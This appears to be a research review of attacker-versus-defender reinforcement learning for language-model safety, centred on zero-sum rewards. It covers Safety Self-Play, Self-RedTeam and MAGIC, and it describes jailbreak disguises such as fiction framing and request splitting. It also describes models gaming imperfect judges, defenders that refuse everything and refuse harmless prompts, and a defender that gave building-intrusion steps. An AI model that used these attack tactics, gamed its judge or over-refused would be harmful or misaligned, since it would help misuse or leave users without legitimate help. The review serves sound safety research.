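# Zero-sum rewards between attacker and defender in language-model training, and whether they prevent degenerate solutions

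## What are the attacker, the defender and the zero-sum reward?

Adversarial safety training methods aim to make a language model harder to misuse. One model, the attacker, writes prompts meant to draw out harmful text, such as instructions for a crime or private data. Another model, the defender, answers them. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores each exchange. Training then shifts the attacker towards prompts that draw out harmful text and the defender towards replies that avoid it. In some systems, a single model plays both roles, which differ only in the instructions it receives.

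Training has to turn the judge's score into one reward for the attacker and another for the defender. In many methods, whatever the attacker gains the defender loses, which game theorists call zero-sum. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) claims that this coupling stabilises training and prevents degenerate solutions. A degenerate solution is an outcome that lasts, or earns high reward, without achieving the purpose of the training, such as a model that refuses every request.

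### One training step

A step begins with a seed, a short, undisguised request. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the example "develop a program that deletes government files". They pair such seeds with harmless lookalikes, in this case a request for a program that reads public government files. The attacker rewrites the seed to make its purpose harder to spot, perhaps by presenting the task as a clean-up exercise for a trainee system administrator. The defender receives only the rewritten prompt and replies to it.

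The judge then scores the reply. Wang and colleagues use a scale from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for a reply that does exactly what the seed asked. The attacker's reward is (score − 1)/4 and the defender's is (5 − score)/4, so a score of 4 gives the attacker 0.75 and the defender 0.25. Training then updates the attacker and the defender once each before the next batch of seeds.

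Real systems add to this basic setup. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's system of the same name, in which the attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting one. Only the submitted attack counts, and an attack that breaks the rules of the exercise earns nothing.

### How a reward changes a model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible output and draws its text from those probabilities. Reinforcement learning adjusts them using nothing but a number for each finished output; nobody shows the model a better answer. The usual tool is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for a model that acts). For a prompt x and an output y, the average update is

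E[ A(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, and ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make y more likely. The advantage, A, is how much better y scored than the average of the outputs around it. Outputs with above-average reward therefore become more likely and the rest less likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as maximum likelihood weighted by reward.

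Suppose the attacker writes four prompts and the replies score 4, 2, 1 and 1. Its rewards are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Subtracting their average, 0.25, gives advantages of 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25. The update raises the probability of the first prompt, leaves the second alone and lowers the other two. For the defender, the same four exchanges give rewards of 0.25, 0.75, 1 and 1. Its advantages are −0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, which are the attacker's advantages with the signs reversed.

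Subtracting an average from the reward reduces the noise in the update without biasing it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a short proof that the subtraction adds no bias. For any number b that does not depend on the output, the average of b · ∇ log π(y | x) equals b times the gradient of the sum of all the probabilities. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero.

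Left to itself, this procedure chases whatever the judge happens to pay for. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective", and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard remedy, a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). Training then maximises the average of

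r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where r is the reward, π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the starting point of the training, and β sets the price of moving away from it. A word to which the trained model gives probability 0.2 and the reference model 0.1 costs β times log 2, or about 0.69β. With a small β a model can drift a long way in pursuit of reward. With a large one it barely learns.

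### Zero-sum and constant-sum rewards

Write u for the attacker's reward and v for the defender's. In a zero-sum game u + v = 0 for every exchange, whatever the two sides write; the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to generative adversarial networks, defines it the same way in terms of costs. The rewards of Wang and colleagues add up to 1, which makes their game constant-sum. The difference is bookkeeping. If u + v = c, then

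(u − c/2) + (v − c/2) = 0

and since a constant shifts the average by exactly as much as it shifts each reward, every advantage stays where it was. Both versions train the same models.

This works only because c is the same for every exchange. If the defender also gets a bonus for helpful replies, with no matching penalty for the attacker, the sum depends on what the defender writes, and some exchanges are better than others for the two sides combined. KL penalties have a similar effect. If each side has one, the two training objectives add up to c minus both penalties, which change as the models change. In such a system, "zero-sum" describes the judge's rewards accurately but the full objective only loosely.

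### Minimax and equilibrium

With u + v constant, one number describes the whole contest. The attacker's training pushes the average of u up and the defender's pushes it down:

min over defenders of ( max over attackers of E[u] )

This is the minimax problem of finding the defender whose worst case is least bad. A toy example with invented numbers shows what a solution looks like. Suppose the attacker can use two tactics, presenting a request as fiction or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces, and the defender can specialise in spotting one or the other. The table gives the probability that an attack succeeds, which is the attacker's reward. The defender's reward is 1 minus that probability.

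| | Defender specialises in fiction | Defender specialises in splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses fiction | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Attacker splits the request | 0.5 | 0.3 |

A defender that commits to one column should choose the left, where the attacker succeeds at most 0.5 of the time, compared with 0.7 in the right. An attacker that commits to one row can guarantee itself only 0.3, by splitting. Mixing closes the gap between 0.3 and 0.5. If the defender uses each specialism in half of its exchanges, fiction succeeds with probability ½ · 0.1 + ½ · 0.7 = 0.4 and splitting with ½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.3 = 0.4, so the attacker gains nothing by favouring either. If the attacker uses fiction a quarter of the time and splitting the rest, its success rate is 0.4 against both columns, so the defender gains nothing by changing.

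That pair of mixtures is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own alone. In a finite zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are also the minimax strategies, and every equilibrium gives the same average reward. Neither property is guaranteed in games generally. The definition only requires that neither player can gain by switching alone, so attacks can still succeed at equilibrium, as four in ten do here.

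### Where the framing came from

The attacker-defender setup descends directly from the generative adversarial network. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) trained a generator to produce fake data and a discriminator to tell the fakes from real samples, and compared the two to counterfeiters and police. The networks share a value function, which the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises. The paper proves that if both networks have unlimited capacity and the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, the generator's output ends up matching the distribution of the real data exactly.

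In practice, the discriminator rejects fakes so confidently early in training that the generator gets almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested a different objective for the generator, which has the same fixed point but gives a stronger gradient. With that change, the two objectives no longer sum to zero. They also warned that the generator can collapse to a few outputs if it trains too long against a discriminator that isn't being updated. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* later described the strict minimax version as interesting mostly because it is easy to analyze theoretically.

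The other half of the framing comes from work on image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats robust training as a minimax problem. An inner maximisation looks for the small change to an image that most increases the classifier's loss, and an outer minimisation trains the classifier on the changed images. The attacker is a search procedure that starts afresh on each image and learns nothing from earlier ones. A solution with a small loss for every permitted change guarantees that no such change fools the network. The trained networks fell short of that guarantee, with over 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on small colour photographs under the strongest attacks tried. Prompts have no comparable set of permitted changes, and searching for the worst prompt is itself a hard problem, which is a good reason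 to train a model to do it.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker model in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* ("red teaming" means testing a system by attacking it). The target was a fixed chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier of offensive text provided the reward. Questions from an untrained attacker drew an offensive reply 3.7% of the time. After reinforcement learning with the lowest KL penalty they tested, the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", and most of those were variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. They suggested that future work could train the attacker and target jointly, as in generative adversarial networks.

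*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) trained an attacker and a target in repeated rounds. In each round, the attacker wrote new prompts and the target answered them. Prompts that drew unsafe answers became training data for the attacker, and answers that scored well on both safety and helpfulness became training data for the target. A flat refusal that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.27 for helpfulness therefore added no training data for either side. The method used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate selected examples, so it had no zero-sum reward. Over four rounds, the rate of violations fell by up to 84.7%.

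Starting in 2025, several groups replaced training in rounds with joint online training, in which the attacker and defender produce new exchanges and both learn from them immediately. Liu and colleagues use self-play with one shared set of parameters, and cite AdvGame and WaltzRL, two systems from 2025, as concurrent work. Wallace and colleagues keep the attacker and a population of defenders as separate models, and gave GPT-Red about as much computing power as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement learning of its recent production models.

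The argument for training both sides at once is that a fixed attacker becomes obsolete once the defender has learned to resist its attacks, and a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks learns little beyond that set. Liu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on static attacks and, separately, through self-play, then tested both versions on a separate benchmark of disguised harmful requests. The attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as having worked, was 50.5% after training on static attacks and 37.2% after self-play. Wallace and colleagues likewise found that defenders improved fastest, and ended up most robust, when trained against an attacker that was also learning. These comparisons support joint training, but they aren't evidence for complementary rewards, because they vary whether the opponent learns but keep the reward rule the same. Wallace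 and colleagues also describe their own rewards as typically asymmetric.

### What counts as degenerate

Five outcomes matter here, and the mechanics above are enough to see how each can arise.

- Blanket refusal. A refusal contains no harmful text, so a judge that looks only for harm gives it full marks. In the toy game this amounts to a third column with a zero in both rows, and the minimax solution is then to play that column always. The cost falls on users with harmless requests (the usual name is over-refusal), and they appear nowhere in the table.

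- An attacker that stops attacking. If every attack in a batch fails equally, every advantage is zero and the judge's reward gives no direction at all. What remains is the KL penalty, which draws the attacker back towards the model it started as.

- A few attacks repeated endlessly, or mode collapse. The questions about invisibility are an example, and they appeared despite a KL penalty that Perez and colleagues had added to prevent exactly this.

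- Endless cycling. In the toy game, a defender that specialises in fiction makes splitting the better attack. The defender's best answer is to specialise in splitting, which makes fiction the better attack again. Two models that each respond to the other's latest move can go round this loop for as long as training lasts, with healthy-looking rewards on both sides and no lasting gain in safety.

- Reward won through the judge's errors. Perez and colleagues warn that classifiers of harmful text are often inaccurate or biased. An attacker can learn to write prompts whose harmless replies trip the classifier, and a defender can learn to phrase harmful replies so that they slip past it. The two rewards still add up to the same constant in both cases, because the sum is fixed whatever score the judge gives.

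## What does the claim that complementary rewards prevent degenerate solutions amount to?

Wang and colleagues make the claim in one sentence of the methods section of their January 2026 paper on Safety Self-Play, a training system. After defining the two rewards, they write that the zero-sum game stabilises self-play and "prevents degenerate solutions where both objectives improve simultaneously". The claim doesn't appear in the abstract of that version or of the one published in July in the conference proceedings *Findings of ACL 2026*. There, they credit using one model for both roles and replaying past failures. They also describe their paper as the first to apply self-play to the safety of language models, although Liu and colleagues had posted their own shared-model system in June 2025.

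Safety Self-Play follows the training step described earlier, with one model in both roles and a harmful goal, such as instructions for stealing someone's identity, as the seed. A separate language model acts as the judge and scores the answer on how far it serves that goal and how seriously it breaks a set of usage rules. The score sets the rewards given earlier, r_att = (score − 1)/4 for the attacker and r_def = (5 − score)/4 for the defender, so a score of 2 gives the attacker 0.25 and the defender 0.75. In one exchange from the paper, the attacker asks for ways into a secure building, claiming to need them for a security audit, and the defender replies with a step-by-step guide. That scores 5, so the attacker gets 1 and the defender gets 0.

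### What the arithmetic settles

The two rewards add up to 1 at every score. If the score moves from 2 to 3, the attacker's reward rises to 0.5 and the defender's falls to 0.5. No change in score can raise both rewards, either in a single exchange or on average over a fixed set of exchanges, so the claim, read literally, is true by definition.

Complementary rewards still rule out a form of collusion in which both roles score well, which is possible when they are scored separately. Suppose one classifier scores how dangerous the attacker's prompt looks and another scores how safe the defender's reply is. A lurid prompt that the defender refuses might get 0.9 from the first and 1 from the second. Neither role can then gain much reward by changing, so training stops finding weaknesses. With complementary rewards, the attacker gets 0 when the defender refuses, so it can only gain reward by finding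 a prompt that draws an unsafe reply.

*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where one model writes both the code and the tests that check it. If the model can see the code while writing the tests, it can make them trivial, because the reward for passing makes up for the penalty for weak testing. The paper's solution is to train two separate models with opposing objectives. The code-writing model is rewarded for the share of tests its code passes. On a problem with no record of earlier failures, the test-writing model's reward gives equal weight to the validity of its tests and the share of them that the code fails.

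Under those rules, a single model that collected both rewards could fall into the trap of writing easy tests to raise its total. With trivial tests that the code always passes, it would get 1 for the code and 0.5 for the tests, or 1.5 in all. With tests that the code fails half the time, it would get 0.5 and 0.75, or 1.25. The sum isn't constant because of the reward for validity, and it rises as the tests get easier. If the two rewards were exactly complementary, the total would be the same for easy and hard tests.

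Joint improvement isn't a fault in every game, although *Be Your Own Red Teamer* treats it as degenerate. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), models trained by self-play on a negotiation task improved substantially when the objective was fully cooperative or only partly competitive. Two scores rising together are a bad sign when they no longer reflect what they were meant to measure. In safety training, it would be good if the attacker got better at finding weaknesses and the defender got better at closing them.

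### What the arithmetic leaves open

A defender that refuses everything earns a reward of 1 and leaves the attacker with 0. One that complies with everything reverses those rewards, and a model stuck halfway gives each side 0.5. All three pairs sum to 1, so the constant sum doesn't determine which outcome training will reach. Wang and colleagues also say that the opposing pulls force the model into "a sophisticated equilibrium of adversarial creativity and safety robustness". The constant sum doesn't establish that training ends there, which would take an argument about the training dynamics or an experiment.

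The broader reading of the claim, that zero-sum rewards generally prevent degenerate outcomes, also has a direct counterexample. In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025) used one model as both a Challenger, which writes instructions, and a Solver, which follows them. The Challenger's reward was the negative of the Solver's average reward, so the game was exactly zero-sum. In some experiments, play eventually degenerated into what they call "adversarial nonsense". With one reward model, the Solver began answering most instructions in Python, whether or not they called for code.

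To fix this, Kuba and colleagues had a frozen copy of the starting model rate the quality of each exchange, and added that rating to both players' rewards. Both players could now gain from the same exchange, so the game was no longer zero-sum, and they report that training could continue more or less indefinitely. The measured benefit was small. On an instruction-following benchmark, the model trained with the quality rating beat the starting model 40.6% of the time, compared with 40.1% for the strictly zero-sum version. Those runs used a different reward model from the one that led to the Python replies, so we can't infer much from them about how bad the collapse was.

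Wallace and colleagues describe their self-play as healthy and stable, even though they use asymmetric rewards, with one check for whether the attack succeeded and another for whether the defender finished its original task. So strict complementarity can't be necessary for stable training, though it might still help.

### One objective for two opponents

Safety Self-Play has an odder feature. Wang and colleagues write the training of both roles as a single maximisation. Leaving replay aside, the model's parameters should maximise

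E[ λ · r_att + r_def ]

where λ is a number that sets how much the attacker's reward counts relative to the defender's. But the rewards are complementary, so we can replace r_def with 1 − r_att:

E[ λ · r_att + 1 − r_att ] = 1 + (λ − 1) · E[ r_att ]

The contest has disappeared. What remains is one quantity, E[r_att], which the whole model tries to push up or down depending on λ. The combined reward for each score looks like this:

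| Judge's score | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (refusal) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.875 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 1 | 1.75 |
| 5 (full compliance) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

Taken literally, the formula implies that the coupling creates degenerate solutions. At λ = 1, every exchange is worth the same, so the model has nothing to learn. Below 1, the best outcome is a score of 1 every time, which the model can achieve by refusing harmful requests, but also by writing attacks too weak to fool any defender. Above 1, the best outcome is a defender that complies with every attack, the opposite of the training's goal.

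The policy gradient shows where the game went. Let G be the goal, p the attacker's prompt and y the defender's reply. Maximising the combined reward means using it to update the probability of the prompt and the probability of the reply alike. For the prompt, the average update is

E[ (λ · r_att + r_def) · ∇ log π(p | G) ] = (λ − 1) · E[ r_att · ∇ log π(p | G) ]

The constant 1 drops out for the same reason that subtracting an average from the reward adds no bias. For the reply, the same substitution gives

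E[ (λ · r_att + r_def) · ∇ log π(y | p) ] = (1 − λ) · E[ r_def · ∇ log π(y | p) ]

With λ = 0.5, the first expression is −0.5 times the update that would improve the attacker, so training teaches the attacker to fail. With λ = 2, the second is the reverse of the update that would improve the defender. This happens because each piece of text also gets credit for the other role's reward, so the prompt gets some reward when the reply is safe, and the reply gets some when it is harmful.

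The way out is to drop those two cross terms. The attacker's tokens (the word fragments that a model writes one at a time) get credit only for r_att, and the defender's tokens only for r_def:

- prompt: λ · E[ r_att · ∇ log π(p | G) ]
- reply: E[ r_def · ∇ log π(y | p) ]

Now one update pushes the judge's score up and the other pushes it down, so the two roles compete again, and λ sets how fast the attacker learns relative to the defender. At λ = 1, the updates need not cancel, because one concerns the probability of a prompt given a goal and the other the probability of a reply given a prompt. But the combined update is no longer the gradient of the single objective. Each role is optimizing its own objective, which depends on what the other role is doing.

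The two updates still change the same parameters, so they might interfere in practice. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports a measurement on a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model playing both roles. The attacker's and defender's gradients did conflict, and applying both to the same weights reduced the squared norm (a measure of size) of the combined update by 0.9%. Under the single objective at λ = 1, the average update would be zero.

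Earlier self-play systems assign credit by role explicitly. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained one model on a word game in which the attacker tries to trick the defender into saying a secret word, and the defender tries to guess the word without saying it by accident. They start from a max-min problem over two strategies. To update the attacker, they hold the defender fixed as a copy of the current model and adjust only the probabilities of the attacker's utterances. The defender gets a corresponding loss. Kuba and colleagues also calculate an advantage for each role and turn each into a separate loss before adding the losses together. They multiply the Challenger's loss by a coefficient that does what λ seems meant to do.

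Safety Self-Play probably does the same. Wang and colleagues cite the word-game paper, and their notation makes the attacker's reward a function of the goal and the prompt, and the defender's a function of the reply, which suggests that they meant to credit the two roles separately. A single objective with λ below 1 would also be unlikely to produce their strong attacker, and one with λ above 1 would be unlikely to produce their safe defender. But they don't give a value for λ, name the reinforcement-learning algorithm, say which tokens each reward applies to, or link to code that would settle the question.

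### Replaying past failures

The second main component of the system is a pool of cases in which one role did badly. When r_att is below 0.5 (a score of 1 or 2), the goal goes into the attacker's half of the pool, to be tried again with a new prompt. When r_def is below 0.5 (a score of 4 or 5), the attacker's prompt goes into the defender's half. A score of 3 gives each role exactly 0.5, so nothing is stored. The defender therefore never revisits these cases, even though the paper's evaluation of the finished model counts a 3 as a successful attack.

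The system picks cases to replay with a rule called an upper confidence bound, which favours low rewards and cases it has rarely revisited. Each case i has the priority

(1 − r̄ᵢ) + c · √( ln N / (nᵢ + 1) )

Here r̄ᵢ is the case's latest reward, nᵢ is the number of times the system has replayed it, N is the number of cases in that half of the pool, and c is √2. Both halves settled at around 80 cases after about 75 training steps. With N = 80, the second term is 2.96 for a case that has never been replayed and 2.09 after one replay. The first term varies much less. Cases leave the pool once their reward reaches 0.5, so if each replay produces one score, the remaining cases have a reward of 0 or 0.25 and a first term of 1 or 0.75. A never-replayed case with a reward of 0.25 therefore outranks a case with a reward of 0 that has been replayed once, by 3.71 to 3.09. At least early on, the rule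 mostly selects the cases that have been replayed least.

Replay also weakens the link between the two rewards. The attacker's replayed reward comes from a stored goal and the defender's from a stored prompt, so they come from different exchanges and neither depends on the other. For example, if the attacker's new prompt for an old goal scores 4, the attacker earns 0.75. If the defender now refuses an old prompt that once fooled it, the defender earns 1, and the two rewards add up to 1.75.

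The reward curves that Wang and colleagues plot show this. Without the pool, the attacker's and defender's curves are near-perfect mirror images that swing around 0.5, with no clear upward trend. With the pool, the curves no longer mirror each other, and both drift upward. Curves averaged over fresh exchanges alone would have to mirror each other, so the plotted averages must include replayed cases.

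The paper's interpretation of these plots is hard to reconcile with its claim. It describes the run without the pool, where the coupling is intact, as highly volatile, with the model overfitting to its current opponent and forgetting what it learned earlier. It describes the run with the pool as stable, and takes the joint rise as a sign that both roles are improving "beyond a purely reactive, zero-sum interaction". The methods section treats joint improvement as the degenerate solution that the coupling prevents, but the appendix treats it as evidence of success and credits the pool for the stability.

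Two players can both become more skilled while their rewards stay level, so reward should be distinguished from ability. The replay-free version became much harder to attack even though its reward curves were flat, as the results below show.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues trained four open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 5,000 harmful goals, then tested them with six existing attack methods on goals that weren't in the training set. One of these methods, GCG, uses the target model's own gradients to find text that breaks its safeguards. The table gives GCG's success rate against each model in percent. In the third column the system has no replay pool, and in the fourth it has one but picks cases from it at random.

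| Model | Before training | No replay | Random replay | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| Vicuna-7B | 91.2 | 9.8 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Llama3-8B | 78.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Mistral3-8B | 84.3 | 9.5 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

Self-play without the pool produces nearly all of the improvement, 80.5 of the 83.5 percentage points for Qwen. The pool's selection rule matters less than the paper suggests. Random replay has a slightly lower attack success rate than the full system in four places, three of them on Mistral, although the paper says the full system has the lowest rate throughout. The paper also gives two values for the full system on Vicuna against a set of simple adaptive attacks, 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in the comparison of components. The other five Vicuna figures match, so one of the two is presumably a typo.

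Safety Self-Play usually outperforms other defences, though it beats the best of them by small margins. ACE-Safety, which also trains attack and defence together, let through 2.5% of GCG attacks on Qwen. On Vicuna it let through 8.5%, slightly fewer than Safety Self-Play's 8.8%.

In these runs, the attacker was also still effective after training and didn't settle on a handful of prompts. Prompts from the Qwen attacker succeeded 84.5% of the time against Qwen3-8B and 59.0% against GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained with an explicit reward for variety, succeeded 83.0% and 57.5% of the time. The two also scored almost identically on a measure of how little their prompts repeat each other. The paper doesn't report how well the Qwen model attacked before training, so we can't tell how much of its skill came from the game.

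Training made the models worse at other tasks. When three of them were tested on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, all 18 scores fell. Qwen went from 91.6% to 87.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 79.5% to 72.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Llama's GSM8K score fell furthest, from 84.5% to 75.3%. ACE-Safety usually lowered scores more, but these losses are not trivial. Neither reward depends on whether the model stays good at mathematics, so the two still add up to 1 even as its mathematics gets worse. The trained models also refused about a quarter of the harmless prompts in a test of over-refusal.

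None of this tests the claim about complementary rewards. Besides the two changes to replay, the only other ablation (a run with a component removed or changed) gave each role its own model. In all three, the attacker's reward was 1 minus the defender's. The comparison with *MART*, which has no zero-sum reward, doesn't isolate the effect of zero-sum rewards either. GCG succeeded 26.8% of the time against the version of Qwen trained with *MART*, far more often than against Safety Self-Play, but *MART* also learns by imitating selected examples, while Safety Self-Play uses reinforcement learning. A proper test would keep the model, judge, goals and replay pool the same and change only the attacker's reward, for instance by adding a bonus for variety that doesn't lower the defender's reward.

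## What does a zero-sum equilibrium guarantee about safety?

The Safety Self-Play experiments do not test the claim about complementary rewards, but there is a theoretical case for such rewards. Liu and colleagues prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium answers every possible prompt safely, and they use this result to motivate the design of Self-RedTeam, their self-play system.

### A floor under the defender's average reward

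In the game Liu and colleagues analyse, the attacker sends a prompt p and the defender answers with a reply y. A reward model gives the pair a score v(p, y) between −1 and 1. A harmful reply scores −1, and a safe one scores 0 or more depending on its quality. They assume a plain refusal scores 0, because it is safe but of little use. The defender's reward is v and the attacker's is −v.

R(p) is the average score of the defender's replies to a prompt p. By the theorem, R(p) ≥ 0 at a Nash equilibrium for every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

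1. The defender could always switch to refusing everything, which would earn it 0. At equilibrium it can't gain by switching, so its average reward there, V, must be at least 0.
2. Suppose that R(p₀) were negative for some prompt p₀. The attacker could then send p₀ every time. Its own average reward would rise from −V, which is at most 0, to −R(p₀), which is positive. But at equilibrium the attacker can't gain by switching either, so no such prompt exists.

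Zero-sum rewards matter in the second step because every loss to the defender is a gain to the attacker, so the attacker benefits from exploiting any weak spot. An attacker that is also rewarded for something else might leave a weak spot unexploited. Suppose it also receives a bonus of 0.3 for varying its prompts. If V = 0, it will not exploit a prompt with R(p) = −0.2, because sending that prompt every time would gain it 0.2 but lose it the 0.3 bonus. In general, a bonus of up to b lowers the floor from 0 to −b.

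The first step requires only that refusing scores at least 0, so a defender that refuses everything fully meets the theorem's standard of safety.

### Prompts that the attacker never sends

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that this guarantee is too weak because a Nash equilibrium ignores that the defender moves second, after seeing the prompt. It also points out that the average reward can be at least 0 even when some individual replies are harmful.

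A small example shows how. Prompt A asks for something so dangerous that refusing, which scores 0, is the best the defender can do. Prompt B is a delicate medical question, where a careful answer scores +1 and a dangerous one −1. The attacker always sends A and the defender always refuses it. If B ever came up, the defender would give the careful answer two thirds of the time and the dangerous one a third of the time, so

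R(B) = ⅔ · 1 + ⅓ · (−1) = ⅓

This is a Nash equilibrium. The defender can't do better on A, and improving its replies to B wouldn't raise its reward because the attacker never sends B. The attacker gets 0 by sending A and would get −⅓ by sending B. But someone who asked B would get a dangerous answer one time in three. With scores between −1 and 1, an average of 0 allows harmful replies up to half the time.

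The gap is narrower than Wen and colleagues suggest, though. If the defender sometimes answers a prompt the attacker sends with a reply that scores below the best available one, it could raise its reward by dropping that reply. So at a Nash equilibrium, all replies to the prompts the attacker sends are safe, and the guarantee is limited to the average score only for unsent prompts. Liu and colleagues also write the defender's reply as a single output for each prompt. For a defender like that, such as a model that always picks its most probable next token, R(p) is the score of that one reply, and their theorem rules out harmful replies to any prompt.

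Unsent prompts still matter a great deal, because they include nearly everything that real users and real attackers will write.

### The best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with a stricter concept, the subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is whatever remains to be played from some point onwards, in this case the defender's reply once a prompt has arrived. The strategies must form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those that never come up. Here that means two conditions:

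- for every prompt p, the defender's replies maximise the average of v(p, y);
- the attacker's prompts maximise its own average reward, given those replies.

The example fails the first condition because the defender would raise its average on prompt B from ⅓ to 1 by giving the careful answer every time.

The theorem assumes that every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal, that scores at least 0. Under that assumption, every reply the defender has any chance of giving at a subgame-perfect equilibrium scores at least 0. To prove this, take any prompt p and let M be the highest score any reply to p can get.

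1. M is at least 0, because the fallback is one of the possible replies.
2. By always giving a top-scoring reply, the defender would average M, and nothing can beat that. Its average at equilibrium must therefore be M.
3. If it had any chance of giving a reply that scored less than M, no other reply could make up the difference, and its average would be below M.
4. So every reply it might give scores exactly M, which is at least 0.

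The proof also needs some reply to reach M. A maximum reply length guarantees this by making the number of possible replies finite. Wen and colleagues assume for simplicity that the equilibrium is unique, but the proof doesn't use that assumption.

The proof of Wen and colleagues' theorem doesn't use the attacker's reward. The theorem would hold even if the attacker were rewarded for variety or picked its prompts at random, so it doesn't support using complementary rewards. It also assumes much more about the defender than Liu and colleagues' version does. It requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, so safety follows almost by definition if a safe reply is always available. In Liu and colleagues' version, the defender's average reward stays up on prompts the attacker doesn't send because the attacker would exploit any weak spot.

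A language model can only get close to such an equilibrium, because it gives every possible reply some probability. Getting close would still make harmful replies rare. Suppose that harmful replies score −1, the maximum score is M, and the defender gives harmful replies to some prompt with probability q. Its average score on that prompt is then at most M − q(1 + M). If that average is within 0.01 of M, q is at most 1%.

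### Rewards outside the zero-sum game

Liu and colleagues use more complicated rewards in training than in their theorem. The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses the same amount for a harmful one. It also receives a second reward that depends on whether it refused harmful prompts and answered harmless ones. The attacker receives the negative of both rewards, so this part of the game is exactly zero-sum.

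Other reward terms are not zero-sum. The attacker and defender each gain reward for separating their private reasoning from their public answer in the required format, and lose reward if they don't. The attacker also gains reward if its rewritten prompt is harmful when the seed is harmful or harmless when the seed is harmless, and loses reward otherwise. Training also includes a KL penalty with β = 0.01, and supervised learning on ordinary requests to preserve the model's conversational ability.

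In an appendix, Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. They reinterpret the format and faithfulness rewards as limits on which strategies are allowed. Both players must use the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. Within those limits the game is still zero-sum, and they say the theorem applies to it "verbatim". Since nobody can impose hard limits on a neural network, training uses penalties with a weight λ. As λ grows, the penalised game approaches the constrained one, and for a large finite λ the error is bounded.

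The proof does not carry over verbatim, because its first step relies on a defender that refuses everything, which the new limits forbid. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely would work in its place, but the proof then has to assume that such a defender is available. The second step also needs a change, because an attacker that always sends p₀ no longer writes harmless prompts. If p₀ is harmful, the attacker can send it for harmful seeds only.

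The extra rewards themselves weaken the guarantee less than one might expect. An attacker can put any prompt in the correct format, so the format reward doesn't discourage prompts that the defender handles badly. The faithfulness reward depends only on whether the prompt and seed are of the same kind, so an attacker that has found a harmful prompt the defender handles badly can send it whenever the seed is harmful and still collect the reward.

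The KL penalty has a small effect too. The replies that maximise reward minus the penalty have probabilities proportional to

π₀(y | p) · exp( v(p, y) / β )

where π₀ is the starting model. A harmful reply therefore never disappears completely. But on the theorem's scale it scores 1 less than a refusal, so with β = 0.01 its odds against a refusal fall by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. A defender at this optimum would be safe for all practical purposes.

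The weaker assumption is that training gets close to the optimum. Liu and colleagues note that the defender's share of harmless replies levels off near 100% during training, and take this as a sign that the penalties are strong enough. But that figure comes from the prompts used in training. On WildJailbreak, a separate benchmark, their 14-billion-parameter model still let through 37.2% of attacks, down from 74.2% before training.

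### How MAGIC trains its two models

MAGIC is also the name of the training system that Wen and colleagues built around their theorem. It uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. An ordinary chat model often refuses to rewrite harmful requests, so the attacker first learns by imitation from 8,800 disguised requests. These use 20 techniques, such as role play, slang and translation, with step-by-step reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reinforcement learning then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless seed prompts.

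A classifier called Qwen3Guard acts as the judge. A safe reply earns the defender 1 and an unsafe one costs it 1. It gains another 0.5 for refusing when the seed was harmful or answering when the seed was harmless, and loses 0.5 otherwise. For the three most common outcomes, the defender's reward is:

| | Refuses | Answers safely | Answers unsafely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful seed | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
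| Harmless seed | 0.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

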